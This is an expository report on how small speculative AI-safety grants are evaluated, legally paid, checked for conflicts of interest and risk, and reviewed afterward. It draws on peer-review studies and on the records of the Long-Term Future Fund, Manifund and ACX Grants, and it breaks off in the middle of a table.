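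Reviewers should write down their opinions of a proposal before they discuss it. Researchers in Wisconsin copied the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the reviewers' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within each panel but −0.05 between panels. The members of each panel had persuaded one another, and a different panel would probably have chosen different projects.

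UW–Madison, where the researchers work, describes this as a problem of telling proposals apart once the weaker ones are gone, which is harder than judging a mixed group. But in another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had rejected, and they still agreed little.

Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether the poorer applications deserved funding 81–82% of the time, but agreed on the best ones only 33–35% of the time. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since two reviewers who reject most applications will often reject the same ones.

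*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports an exception. Experts assessing applications for a European research programme largely agreed, even before discussion. Its authors think this may be partly because most of the proposals were very good. Reviewers who give nearly everyone a high score will agree with each other, but their scores won't help much in choosing between applicants.

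Disagreement matters less if the final scores predict results, and an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants found that they did to some extent. Among scientists with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but included only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds proposals with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had used the scores to pick half of these grants, a project in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being picked, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

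Both results can be true, because expert reviewers can recognise clearly weaker proposals but rank the good ones little better than chance. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the best 20% of proposals and choose among them at random, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for one of its programmes. But both analyses include only funded projects, so they can't show how many good ideas reviewers rejected.

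Stafford found in *Distributed Peer Review* that repeating one selection process would be very unlikely to produce the same winners. Stafford also mentions Dutch research in which two panels saw the same proposals and agreed only a little more than chance would predict.

Funders usually average reviewers' scores, which also puts unconventional ideas at a disadvantage because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments*. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged scores too, and its threshold in 2023 was 2.9. A project with scores of 5, 5 and −2 would have missed it with an average of 2.7, while one that everyone gave a 3 would have passed.

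More reviewers may help with such cases. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, an NIH simulation found four per proposal to be ideal, though a small funder may struggle to find even two. It is easier to ask the reviewer who gave the −2 why they did so. If they think the idea will fail, one enthusiastic evaluator could still support it with a small grant. If they think it could hurt people, the fund should take the low score much more seriously.

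These studies mostly cover established scientists in mature fields, and they measure success in publications and citations. AI safety grantmakers usually have less evidence about an applicant, so there is little reason to expect them to agree with each other more. A simple test would be to have two people score the same 50 applications independently. Until then, it makes sense to reject clearly weak proposals quickly and not spend long ranking the rest.

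### Funding people instead of projects

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH for a grant to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, which involved changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded him but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into that project, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result.

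Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and then test whether this kind of freedom helps scientists more generally. They studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US research charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically supports scientists for five years at a time, usually renews the first appointment even after early failures, and lets them change direction. The NIH pays for specific projects with planned results and is less forgiving about renewals.

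The comparison group came from 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still depended on other grants, especially from the NIH. The estimated effect of an HHMI appointment was 39% more papers, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%, after adjustment for differences such as earlier publications and funding. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

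HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so it may have picked people who were about to do something bold anyway. The appointments also came with a lot of money, and HHMI scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. A writer at the science blog Nintil suspects the effect is too large to be true and notes that HHMI supports a very narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model would work on a larger scale.

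HHMI looked for people who had already made an important discovery while running their own laboratory. An unknown engineer applying for a first six-month stipend has no such record, so the HHMI study is more relevant to later grants. Once someone has done good work with $30,000, the study is a reason to support them for a year or two without fixing every step in advance.

The study also suggests caution in judging research by short pilots. HHMI scientists pulled ahead of the others only four or five years after appointment, so a funder looking for important results after six months would have found none. A pilot can show whether a method works at all or whether a person can finish things, but usually not whether the research will matter.

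### Do the grantmakers know what they are doing?

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a criticism of how AI safety funders make decisions. The critic looked up the careers of the grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation. Nearly all their experience came from inside effective altruism.

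Inexperienced staff can learn on the job if they see which grants succeed. The critic argued that this is almost impossible in AI policy, because the outcome that matters is whether a catastrophe happens, and once one does, it is too late to improve.

The critic proposed a published scoring system as a remedy. In an earlier job, the critic had helped American counties choose which homelessness services to fund. Applicants knew in advance that a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Under the proposal, staff at an AI safety fund could overrule the score but would have to explain why in writing.

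The critic had a personal stake in this because all the main funders had turned the group down, and it had stopped operating for lack of money. The rejection emails contained no scores, and some gave hardly any reasons.

The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser says Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, have watched what became of them, and have information outsiders can't see. A former colleague also defends the record, pointing to early grants such as the one to MATS, but admits that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. These claims may be true, but donors outside Coefficient can't check them.

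One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told the critic that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria, which is wrong, since other foundations use scoring systems. The manager argued more convincingly that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles, and that a single scoring system would have removed useful variety. Another manager had once suggested estimating how many millionths of a catastrophe each grant would prevent, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. A grantmaker elsewhere worried that applicants would do useless things to score points, such as holding hundreds of meetings with congressional staff.

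The Norwegian evidence suggests that a scoring system would help less than the critic hopes. Since 2019, three of the four funders have scored applications on the same three criteria (excellence, impact and implementation), and their reviewers still disagree a lot. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to help only a little. They also cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training that found no clearly effective method, so hiring people trained at conventional foundations may not make much difference either. Scoring also works best when there is something to count, such as apartments, and early research has no good equivalent.

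The critic is right that grantmakers get little evidence about whether their grants prevent a catastrophe. But within months they can see whether a person finished the work, whether the method passed its first test and whether other researchers used it. Habryka changed his mind about Turner's research based on this kind of evidence.

This kind of learning is much easier when grantmakers write down what they expect. Longview says its recommendations to donors include numerical predictions. For the engineer's grant, the donor could take five minutes to write "40% chance of a public result within eight months, 10% chance that another research group uses the method within two years". After 30 grants, the donor can check whether things they called 40% likely happened about 40% of the time.

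### Waiting for odd ideas or going to find them

Open applications and active grantmaking tend to find different kinds of neglected work. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps Coefficient wanted to fill include a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for checking that parties keep to AI agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. These projects are neglected but not odd, since a funder already understands why they matter and only needs someone to run them.

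The former Coefficient grantmaker found that even a week spent looking into a subject nobody on the team had properly examined could uncover exciting opportunities. But a search like this begins with a subject the staff already think is promising, so an idea that no grantmaker would have thought of has to come from someone else, through an open form, a regrantor or a chance conversation.

Active grantmaking also removes a useful check. When a stranger applies, the person judging the idea didn't invent it. A grantmaker who designs a project, recruits its founder and then recommends the grant has a stake in all three decisions, so a colleague who wasn't involved should look for the proposal's weakest point.

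Many grants combine the two approaches. Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety at Coefficient, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for research, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. Grantmakers can also suggest a different budget, propose an extra hire or make the second half of the money depend on progress.

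This advice can improve an ordinary proposal but ruin an unusual one. An applicant who needs the money will probably accept a grantmaker's suggestions, even one to drop the strangest part of the plan. Capecchi could ignore the NIH's advice because his grant allowed it. Before suggesting changes, a grantmaker could ask which one part of the project the applicant would most want to keep, and leave that part alone.

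## Legal form, conflicts of interest and possible harm

Even after the software engineer convinces a donor that the $40,000 would be well spent, the money may be weeks away, because somebody has to find a legal way to pay a person who isn't a charity. Whoever arranges the grant should also ask whether the donor likes the plan mainly because they like the engineer, and who could be hurt if the work succeeds.

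### Paying someone who isn't a charity

An American donor can simply give the engineer their own money. They get no tax deduction, and may have to report a gift of more than $19,000 to one person in 2026, though few would owe tax on it. But many large donors have already put money into a foundation or donor-advised fund and taken the deduction, so they have to follow the rules for charitable money. In outline, those rules are:

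| Recipient | From a public charity | From a private foundation or donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Yes, for charitable work, with records | A foundation usually needs advance approval from the tax authority for its way of selecting people. A donor-advised fund can't pay individuals |
| Company | Yes, if the money pays for charitable work | Yes, with formal monitoring |
| Foreign group | Yes, if the charity keeps control over the use of the money | Yes, with formal monitoring or evidence that the group is equivalent to a US charity |
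| Advocacy body | Yes, but any lobbying it pays for counts towards the charity's own limit | Yes, with formal monitoring, but not for lobbying |

Formal monitoring, which US law calls expenditure responsibility, means checking the recipient beforehand, signing an agreement about what the money is for, collecting reports on the spending and telling the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about the grant.

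Public charities have more freedom. Revenue Ruling 68-489, IRS guidance from 1968, lets them fund groups that aren't charities if they keep control of the money and make sure it serves charitable purposes. Revenue Ruling 56-304 requires them to keep records of payments to individuals, including the amount, the purpose, how they chose the person and any relationship between that person and the charity's officers or main donors.

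The grants listed on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) website are consistent with these rules. Most charities listed receive "general support", which they can spend as they like. Grants to companies have narrower stated purposes. TamperSec's grant is for hardware security that protects AI models and helps verify agreements, and Apollo Research's is for its work on scheming and governance.

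Advocacy groups often register as social welfare organisations, which can lobby without a fixed limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Ordinary charities can lobby within limits, but they can't support candidates for office. Under a test that most charities can choose to use, one that spends $500,000 a year can spend up to $100,000 of that on lobbying.

Oliver Habryka warns in *Lightcone Commons* that he has found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India. A reader in India replied that the country's restrictions on foreign donations don't cover ordinary business income, so a funder might be able to buy research from someone there under a contract. Habryka thought this was a fair point and said he would look into it.

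### What a fiscal sponsor does

A donor-advised fund can't pay the engineer, but it can pay a charity acting as fiscal sponsor. The sponsor may employ the engineer and run the research as its own project, or pass the money on as a grant and check how the engineer spends it. Sponsors commonly keep 5–10% of the money, which would be $2,000 to $4,000 here.

The sponsor takes legal responsibility for the money and must be free to withhold it if the project stops being charitable. A donor who insists that the money go to one person, whatever the sponsor thinks, could lose the tax deduction.

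Sponsorship is common in this field. In SFF's 2026 main round, about two-fifths of the 115 grants went to a charity or other body with a different name from the project. Ashgro received six of these. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was a new charity when it got $14,838 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017, received another six on behalf of other groups. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at a community foundation in Silicon Valley, which helps explain why so many of its recipients need a sponsor.

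SFF can also pay some grants through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs its rounds. Under SFC's template award letter, the recipient signs the terms and returns a bank form and a W-9, which gives the payer a US taxpayer's tax details. An individual will usually owe income tax on the grant, so the engineer should budget for that.

Lightcone Commons can make payments through a nonprofit or a private company. The nonprofit can sponsor an individual's work if it qualifies as charitable. Otherwise, the company can sign a contract with the individual, but only funders willing to make non-charitable grants can pay for the work.

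### The burden on a host charity

The Long-Term Future Fund was not a separate legal body, so its host, in later years the Centre for Effective Altruism, was responsible for every grant. Most grants caused no difficulty, and those that did were mostly to individuals, companies and groups doing work close to policy or advocacy.

Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund, thought the host's caution was reasonable but preferred to make grants somewhere with fewer constraints. That preference contributed to the fund's closure. The Centre for Effective Altruism is trying to make such grants easier for the Transformative AI Fund, which has the same host and still funds individuals.

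A host has good reason to be careful, because one bad grant can damage all its other work. But the cost of a legal check depends more on the type of recipient than on the size of the grant. A ten-hour check at $50 an hour adds 10% to the cost of a $5,000 grant and only 0.1% to the cost of a $500,000 one. A host that makes many small grants therefore needs standard agreements, or it will spend much of its time on its smallest payments.

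### When everyone knows one another

The former manager who disliked how the Long-Term Future Fund moved money within social circles had left for lack of time, but these doubts were one reason not to return. The former manager wrote that fund managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or support, and that the collapse of FTX had made the lack of supervision more worrying.

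The usual reply is that knowing people is a small grantmaker's main advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz tells donors to start with what they know locally, and Manifund chooses regrantors partly for their contacts. Habryka points out that applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves. A grantmaker who has worked with an applicant for a year is more likely to notice this than one who has only read the application.

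Personal knowledge is useful, but an evaluator knows far more about a friend's strengths than a stranger's. On the Long-Term Future Fund's scale, half a point of goodwill would raise a friend's project from 2.6 to 3.1, above the 2023 bar of 2.9, while a stranger's project at 2.8 would be rejected. The evaluator can avoid much of this problem by acting as a referee, who shares what they know with the other evaluators but does not score the project.

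Strict recusal is hard in such a small field. In the first round of Lightcone Commons, Parikh evaluated applications while heading two of the participating funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which each contributed about $2 million. Habryka ran the platform, evaluated applications and helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which had decided to spend most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons.

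To deal with that last conflict, Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money, according to Manifund. The normal fee is 5%, so this saved the fund about $100,000. The waiver removed Lightcone's direct financial benefit, though Lightcone still gained a larger first round.

Another remedy is to change who supervises whom. EA Funds once depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds met regularly with Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity. *EA Funds organisational update* announced that a board member from outside Open Philanthropy would take over those meetings. Open Philanthropy also offered to match other people's donations, which Zabel hoped would make the funds depend less on its opinion of them.

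Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier than avoiding them, but disclosure is often incomplete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve recommenders, several of whom work at organisations in the field. The other three chose to stay anonymous. Anonymity protects evaluators from lobbying and angry applicants, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether those evaluators have conflicts.

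Written reasons for a grant or ranking help anyone who can read them notice favouritism. Manifund's regrantors usually explain their grants in public. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons don't have to explain their rankings, and they can choose to show any explanation only to funders and other evaluators. Rejected applicants then can't challenge a weak argument as a funder could, because they can't see it.

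### The 2% evaluator fee

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. At that rate, the evaluator who directed about $5 million in the first round would have earned $100,000, or $2,000 an hour for 50 hours of work, although the platform lowers its fees for funders who give large amounts. Good evaluators often have well-paid jobs, so a fee may be necessary to get their time.

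The fee rewards evaluators for attracting funders' money, so they have a reason not to tell a funder that the remaining projects are poor and the money should go unspent. It doesn't directly reward them for favouring one applicant over another.

For small grants, the bigger problem may be the evaluator's time. An evaluator with $1 million to direct earns the same $20,000 whether they choose one large project or 40 projects of $25,000. If each project takes ten hours to assess, they earn $2,000 an hour for the large one and $50 an hour for the small ones. An evaluator who cares about the results may do the extra work anyway, but the fee gives them no reason to. A funder who wants small speculative grants could pay evaluators a fixed amount for each project they investigate, including those they reject.

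A funder that uses its own employee as an evaluator can have the evaluator's fee paid to itself or ask Lightcone to waive it.

### Money from AI companies

Safety groups test AI companies' products, criticise their conduct and propose laws to restrain them, so a donor with shares in those companies has a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor holds $10 million in shares and gives $50,000 to a group that campaigns for stricter rules. If the campaign lowers the share price by 1%, the donor loses $100,000 on the shares. Many donors would accept that loss, but the group can't be sure which ones would.

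Astralis, the British pooled fund, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Manifund reports that Astralis also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and that it has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant.

Coefficient Giving faces a different conflict because it sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or protection against biological threats, and AI policy could affect the value of those companies. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars in such investments by the end of 2027.

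This policy covers Coefficient's investments but not the sources of its donations. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main channels for the new AI wealth. In the same article, Coefficient's chief executive argues that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves. If Anthropic's staff become major donors, Coefficient may use their money to fund the company's critics.

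Refusing all such money would be expensive. As Stan points out, the money expected from founders, employees and the companies themselves comes from the same few firms. A donor who has left a company and sold their shares has much less of a conflict than one who still works there, but Astralis's simple rule is easier for outsiders to check.

Groups that accept the money can protect themselves in other ways, such as by asking large donors about their holdings in AI, accepting only unrestricted gifts and publishing the names of their funders. In *We are committed to transparency*, the research group FAR AI, which does paid work for AI developers, promises to disclose its funding in its papers. It sometimes signs confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but says it will never sign one that threatens its freedom to comment on publicly available models.

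### Safety work that speeds up AI

A technique that makes an AI system safer can also make it more useful, which can bring more money and competition into AI development. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano and other researchers developed it partly to help with alignment, and it later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that this sped up AI only a little and that the research was still worth doing, but others think it did more harm than he suggests.

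Suppose the engineer's project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 5% chance of doing $1 million of harm by helping companies move faster. Its expected value is $50,000, slightly more than its $40,000 cost. If the chance of harm is instead 7%, the expected value falls to $30,000 and the donor should decline to fund it. Nobody can reliably tell 5% from 7%, so the donor should look for ways to make the harm less likely, such as sharing a risky result with a few safety teams before deciding whether to publish it.

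The most disputed grant in the field is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was much larger than a small speculative grant. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through the partnership, which would give it some influence over how OpenAI handled safety, than through the money.

The grant also involved a conflict of interest, which Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time. Two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The disclosure let outsiders take these ties into account, but they couldn't tell from it whether Open Philanthropy would have made the grant to strangers.

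Critics say the foundation gave money and credibility to a company that later accelerated the race to build powerful AI. One commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's job advertisement thought the grant looked terrible in hindsight and wanted Open Philanthropy's successor to publicly examine what went wrong.

The grant's defenders can cite the board seat and argue that OpenAI would have grown anyway. The $30 million was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that the nonprofit received in donations. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so OpenAI might well have found the money elsewhere. The effect of the grant as an endorsement of OpenAI is harder to estimate.

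Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is confident that the company would have raised the same amount without him. But he thinks it is plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to investors who cared about safety helped the company recruit its first staff. A small grant from a respected funder can also help a project recruit, so even $20,000 could do harm if the project is heading in a bad direction.

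### When one optimistic funder is enough

When several funders can each pay for a project alone, as Manifund's regrantors can, the most optimistic one decides whether it is funded. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five funders consider a bad project that would do $100,000 of harm and a good one that would do $100,000 of good. Each funder's estimate of a project's value is off by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $100,000. Each funder approves any project whose estimated value is above zero.

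| How the five funders decide | Bad project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 58% | Almost always |
| All five must approve | Almost never | 42% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Each of these funders has only a 16% chance of approving the bad project, but it is more likely than not that at least one will. Giving every funder a veto prevents this but also blocks most good projects. Averaging their judgments works far better than either approach, though real funders gain less from it because they often rely on the same sources and make the same mistakes.

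Before funding a risky project, a donor can ask other funders what they thought of it. If four of them believed it would do harm, the donor should be much less sure of their own opinion. Their opinions matter less when the worst outcome is six months of wasted salary. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators criticise one another's choices, but nobody can block another funder's grant. This suits most small research projects better than a political campaign.

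### Stopping a grant late

SFC, by contrast, can refuse to handle a grant that SFF's evaluators have recommended, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC asked its panel of outside organisations in 2026 to review 30–35 proposed grants, give a non-binding positive or negative opinion or abstain, and add any comments.

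SFC typically tells recommenders and speculators how many opinions were positive and negative. Only its staff and the funders can see what each organisation said. This makes it easier for the nine organisations to speak freely, but applicants can't answer the criticisms, and five of the nine have not agreed to be identified.

The panel's members also have interests of their own. SFC chose them from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Three of the four named members (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received funding recommendations totalling at least $1.9 million in the same round. Such groups know the work well, but they may compete with the applicants for staff, money and influence. SFC's account of the panel includes no rule for when a member should abstain.

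Funders discover other problems only after they have approved a grant. On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing its main round, SFF publicly withdrew one recommendation. According to Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by the recipient that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It said the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money. The recipient had already received an earlier speculation grant.

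An earlier case shows why a funder should finish its checks before it encourages an applicant. The Future of Life Institute considered a grant to a foundation connected with the Swedish newspaper Nya Dagbladet. Further checks in autumn 2022 showed that the paper had endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right idea that ethnic groups should live apart. In November, the institute told the foundation it would not make the grant, but it still had to explain itself publicly later.

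For a small grant, a few searches and a reference call before the offer will catch many such problems. If the donor wants the right to stop later payments, the agreement should state the grounds, so that the recipient knows the risk before leaving a job.

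## Finding out what past grants achieved

Checks can prevent some bad grants, but funders have to review the rest years later to learn whether they were worth the money. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere did this for two of the fund's early rounds, and was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done it.

### Grantees from 2018 and 2019

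The grantees had at least two years to produce something before the review. Sempere searched for each of them on Google and two discussion sites, then judged whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
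| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell somewhat short | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30–40%. If every grant that met or beat expectations counts as a success, the rate is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If the six grants with very little information also succeeded, the share of grants would be 74%. Those six averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, so the review is least informative about the larger grants. Sempere followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing and found that a few had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

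Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, because a harsh public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and might also be wrong. One covered Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view. Miles also had about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the increase couldn't be credited entirely to the fund. Nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor, but Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected.

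The other assessment covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. The centre's organiser said the grant had kept it open until 2020, after which it covered its own costs. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, based mainly on the organiser's account.

Grantees who had done similar work before their grant did noticeably better than those who hadn't. Conferences and workshops generally went ahead as planned. The results also include work outside AI safety, since the Long-Term Future Fund paid for a biosecurity summit and two years of psychology research in its April 2019 round.

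Sempere was instinctively disappointed by the success rate but thought it might be right for hits-based giving. One commenter worried instead that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another pointed out that about as many grants beat expectations as fell short, which suggested that the fund had predicted its results well. But the expectations in the table are partly Sempere's own reading of the fund's published reasons.

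The bigger problem is that the categories don't measure how much good a grant did. A workshop that went slightly better than planned counts the same as a grant that launched a major organisation. One commenter noted that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the value. In the earlier portfolio of 100 grants, one or two big successes had to justify all the others, and we can't tell from Sempere's review whether the fund had any.

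### Successes that funders name

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's departing chair listed seven public grantees who stood out. They were Manifold Markets, Robert Miles, Vanessa Kosoy, MATS, the academic David Krueger, the AI safety podcast AXRP and a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity's survival.

EA Funds counts more than 820 grants over the fund's life. If every grant was the same size and those seven produced all of the fund's value, each of the seven would have needed to do about 117 times as much good as a grant just at the funding bar for the average grant to meet that bar. The chair wasn't trying to list every success, and didn't estimate how much good any of the seven had done.

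Manifund gives more detail about its best regrants. It asked an AI model to rank all its regrants in hindsight, then chose six from near the top.

| Recipient | Regrants | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million to study AI welfare |
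| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | Built widely used tools for studying the inner workings of AI models |
| WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 | Became the standard test for methods of removing such knowledge |
| ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time project to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about 40 |

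These regrants total about $740,000, or 15% of the $5.1 million Manifund has distributed this way. The tools and the WMDP test are the most convincing successes, because other researchers chose to use them. Apollo is the weakest example of early funding, since it had already received $2 million from other funders.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates the return on donations to Timaeus as if it had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire budget to date.

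The 20% is a guess that Manifund considers conservative. At 5%, the return would be 13 times, making the $143,000 worth $1.9 million.

The estimate also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself each year. If that share was 20%, the 2023 investors would have kept about half of their stake after three more years of fundraising. Their $143,000 would then be worth 27 times as much, or $3.9 million, which is less than the programme's budget.

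Evan Hubinger was the first of four regrantors to offer Timaeus money, and two others added to it because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, so the four did not all find the project independently. Manifund also thinks the regrantors' public comments probably helped Timaeus get $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that year. That fund might have supported Timaeus anyway. Timaeus's founder says the regrants let the team start months earlier, which could matter a lot if powerful AI arrives soon.

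### A mixed portfolio after one to three years

Scott Alexander has published results for a whole portfolio of grants, including the failures. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) covers 73 grants, 40 of them after three years and 33 after one. The grants totaled about $3 million and funded work on AI safety, deworming drugs, chicken welfare, land taxes and other subjects.

At least 17 grantees, or 23%, sent no update. Alexander filled some of the gaps from public information but found nothing about two projects. Two other grantees returned the money.

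Even a detailed update didn't always show whether a grant had worked. One grantee campaigned for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council put a rival proposal on the ballot, apparently to defeat the campaign, and that proposal unexpectedly passed. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call that a success.

Several grants helped AI safety in ways nobody had planned. A grantee who lost an election now works at an AI policy think tank. A team building software to check drug trials switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. Good Ancestors, an Australian lobbying group that grew out of a small exploratory grant, was a more direct success. Alexander credits it with getting Australia's government to sign an international declaration on AI safety.

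Alexander was most impressed by the advocacy groups but wondered whether lobbyists are better at making their work sound successful. He was disappointed that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, unknown teams, although Manifold was an exception. When he had doubted that a clever idea would lead to anything useful, he had almost always been right.

These lessons suggest that funders shouldn't support someone just because they are obscure. But people with strong credentials can more easily raise money elsewhere, so their success may owe less to the grant.

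As a rough check on the programme's value, Alexander estimated that startups from the two rounds were worth $50 million. An investor who funds companies at the start might own 5% of that, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to startups, so if the rest did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. The total of $12.5 million is about four times the programme's cost.

Much of the startup value came from Manifold, and nobody knows whether the charitable projects did as well as the startups. If they did only a tenth as well, the total would be $3.5 million, barely more than the cost. Alexander treated the estimate only as a sanity check. He leaned towards running another round but didn't think the results made that an obvious choice.

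### What people say changed their careers

Asya Bergal, the former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, now works at Coefficient Giving on a team that tries to bring more people into AI safety. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), she reports a 2023 survey in which the team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%.

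This is good evidence that the programmes influenced people who stayed in the field, but the survey couldn't count those who attended the same events and went on to do something else. The team was also evaluating its own grants, and respondents often named established organisations rather than projects with a small first grant.

More recent evidence may come from the Transformative AI Fund, whose quarterly reports are due to include assessments of impact.

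### Why these results can't rank grants by size

Several funders can claim the same success. Marius Hobbhahn began doing safety research on the side with a Long-Term Future Fund grant, attended MATS and then founded Apollo. Apollo got money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund's regrantors. Manifold counts as a success for both the Long-Term Future Fund and ACX Grants. Adding up the funders' lists would count some projects two or three times.

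Failures are harder to find. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023 asked the fund not to report publicly on their grants. Some may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't learn from their results. Funders also rarely track the applicants they reject, so nobody knows how many succeeded without the money.

Large foundations choose their success stories in the same way. A few spectacular small grants can't show how the average small grant compares with the average large one. To find that out, someone would need to review every grant in both groups, use the same measure of success, and divide each group's total good by the money spent.

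Later fundraising is also a poor measure of success in AI safety. Resolution's $160 million shows that Coefficient thinks highly of it, but the funding is too recent to have paid for much research. If Coefficient is wrong about Resolution, the early grants to Timaeus may have helped misdirect that money.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a donor gives a project its first $30,000, a foundation later gives it $2 million, and the project does as much good as $5 million spent on grants that just meet the funding bar. The foundation could have spent its $2 million on such grants instead, so the surplus is about $3 million.

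Suppose also that there was a 60% chance nobody would have started the project without the first grant, and that without the foundation, the project would have ended after a pilot worth only what it cost.

| How to divide the $3 million surplus | Early donor | Foundation | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
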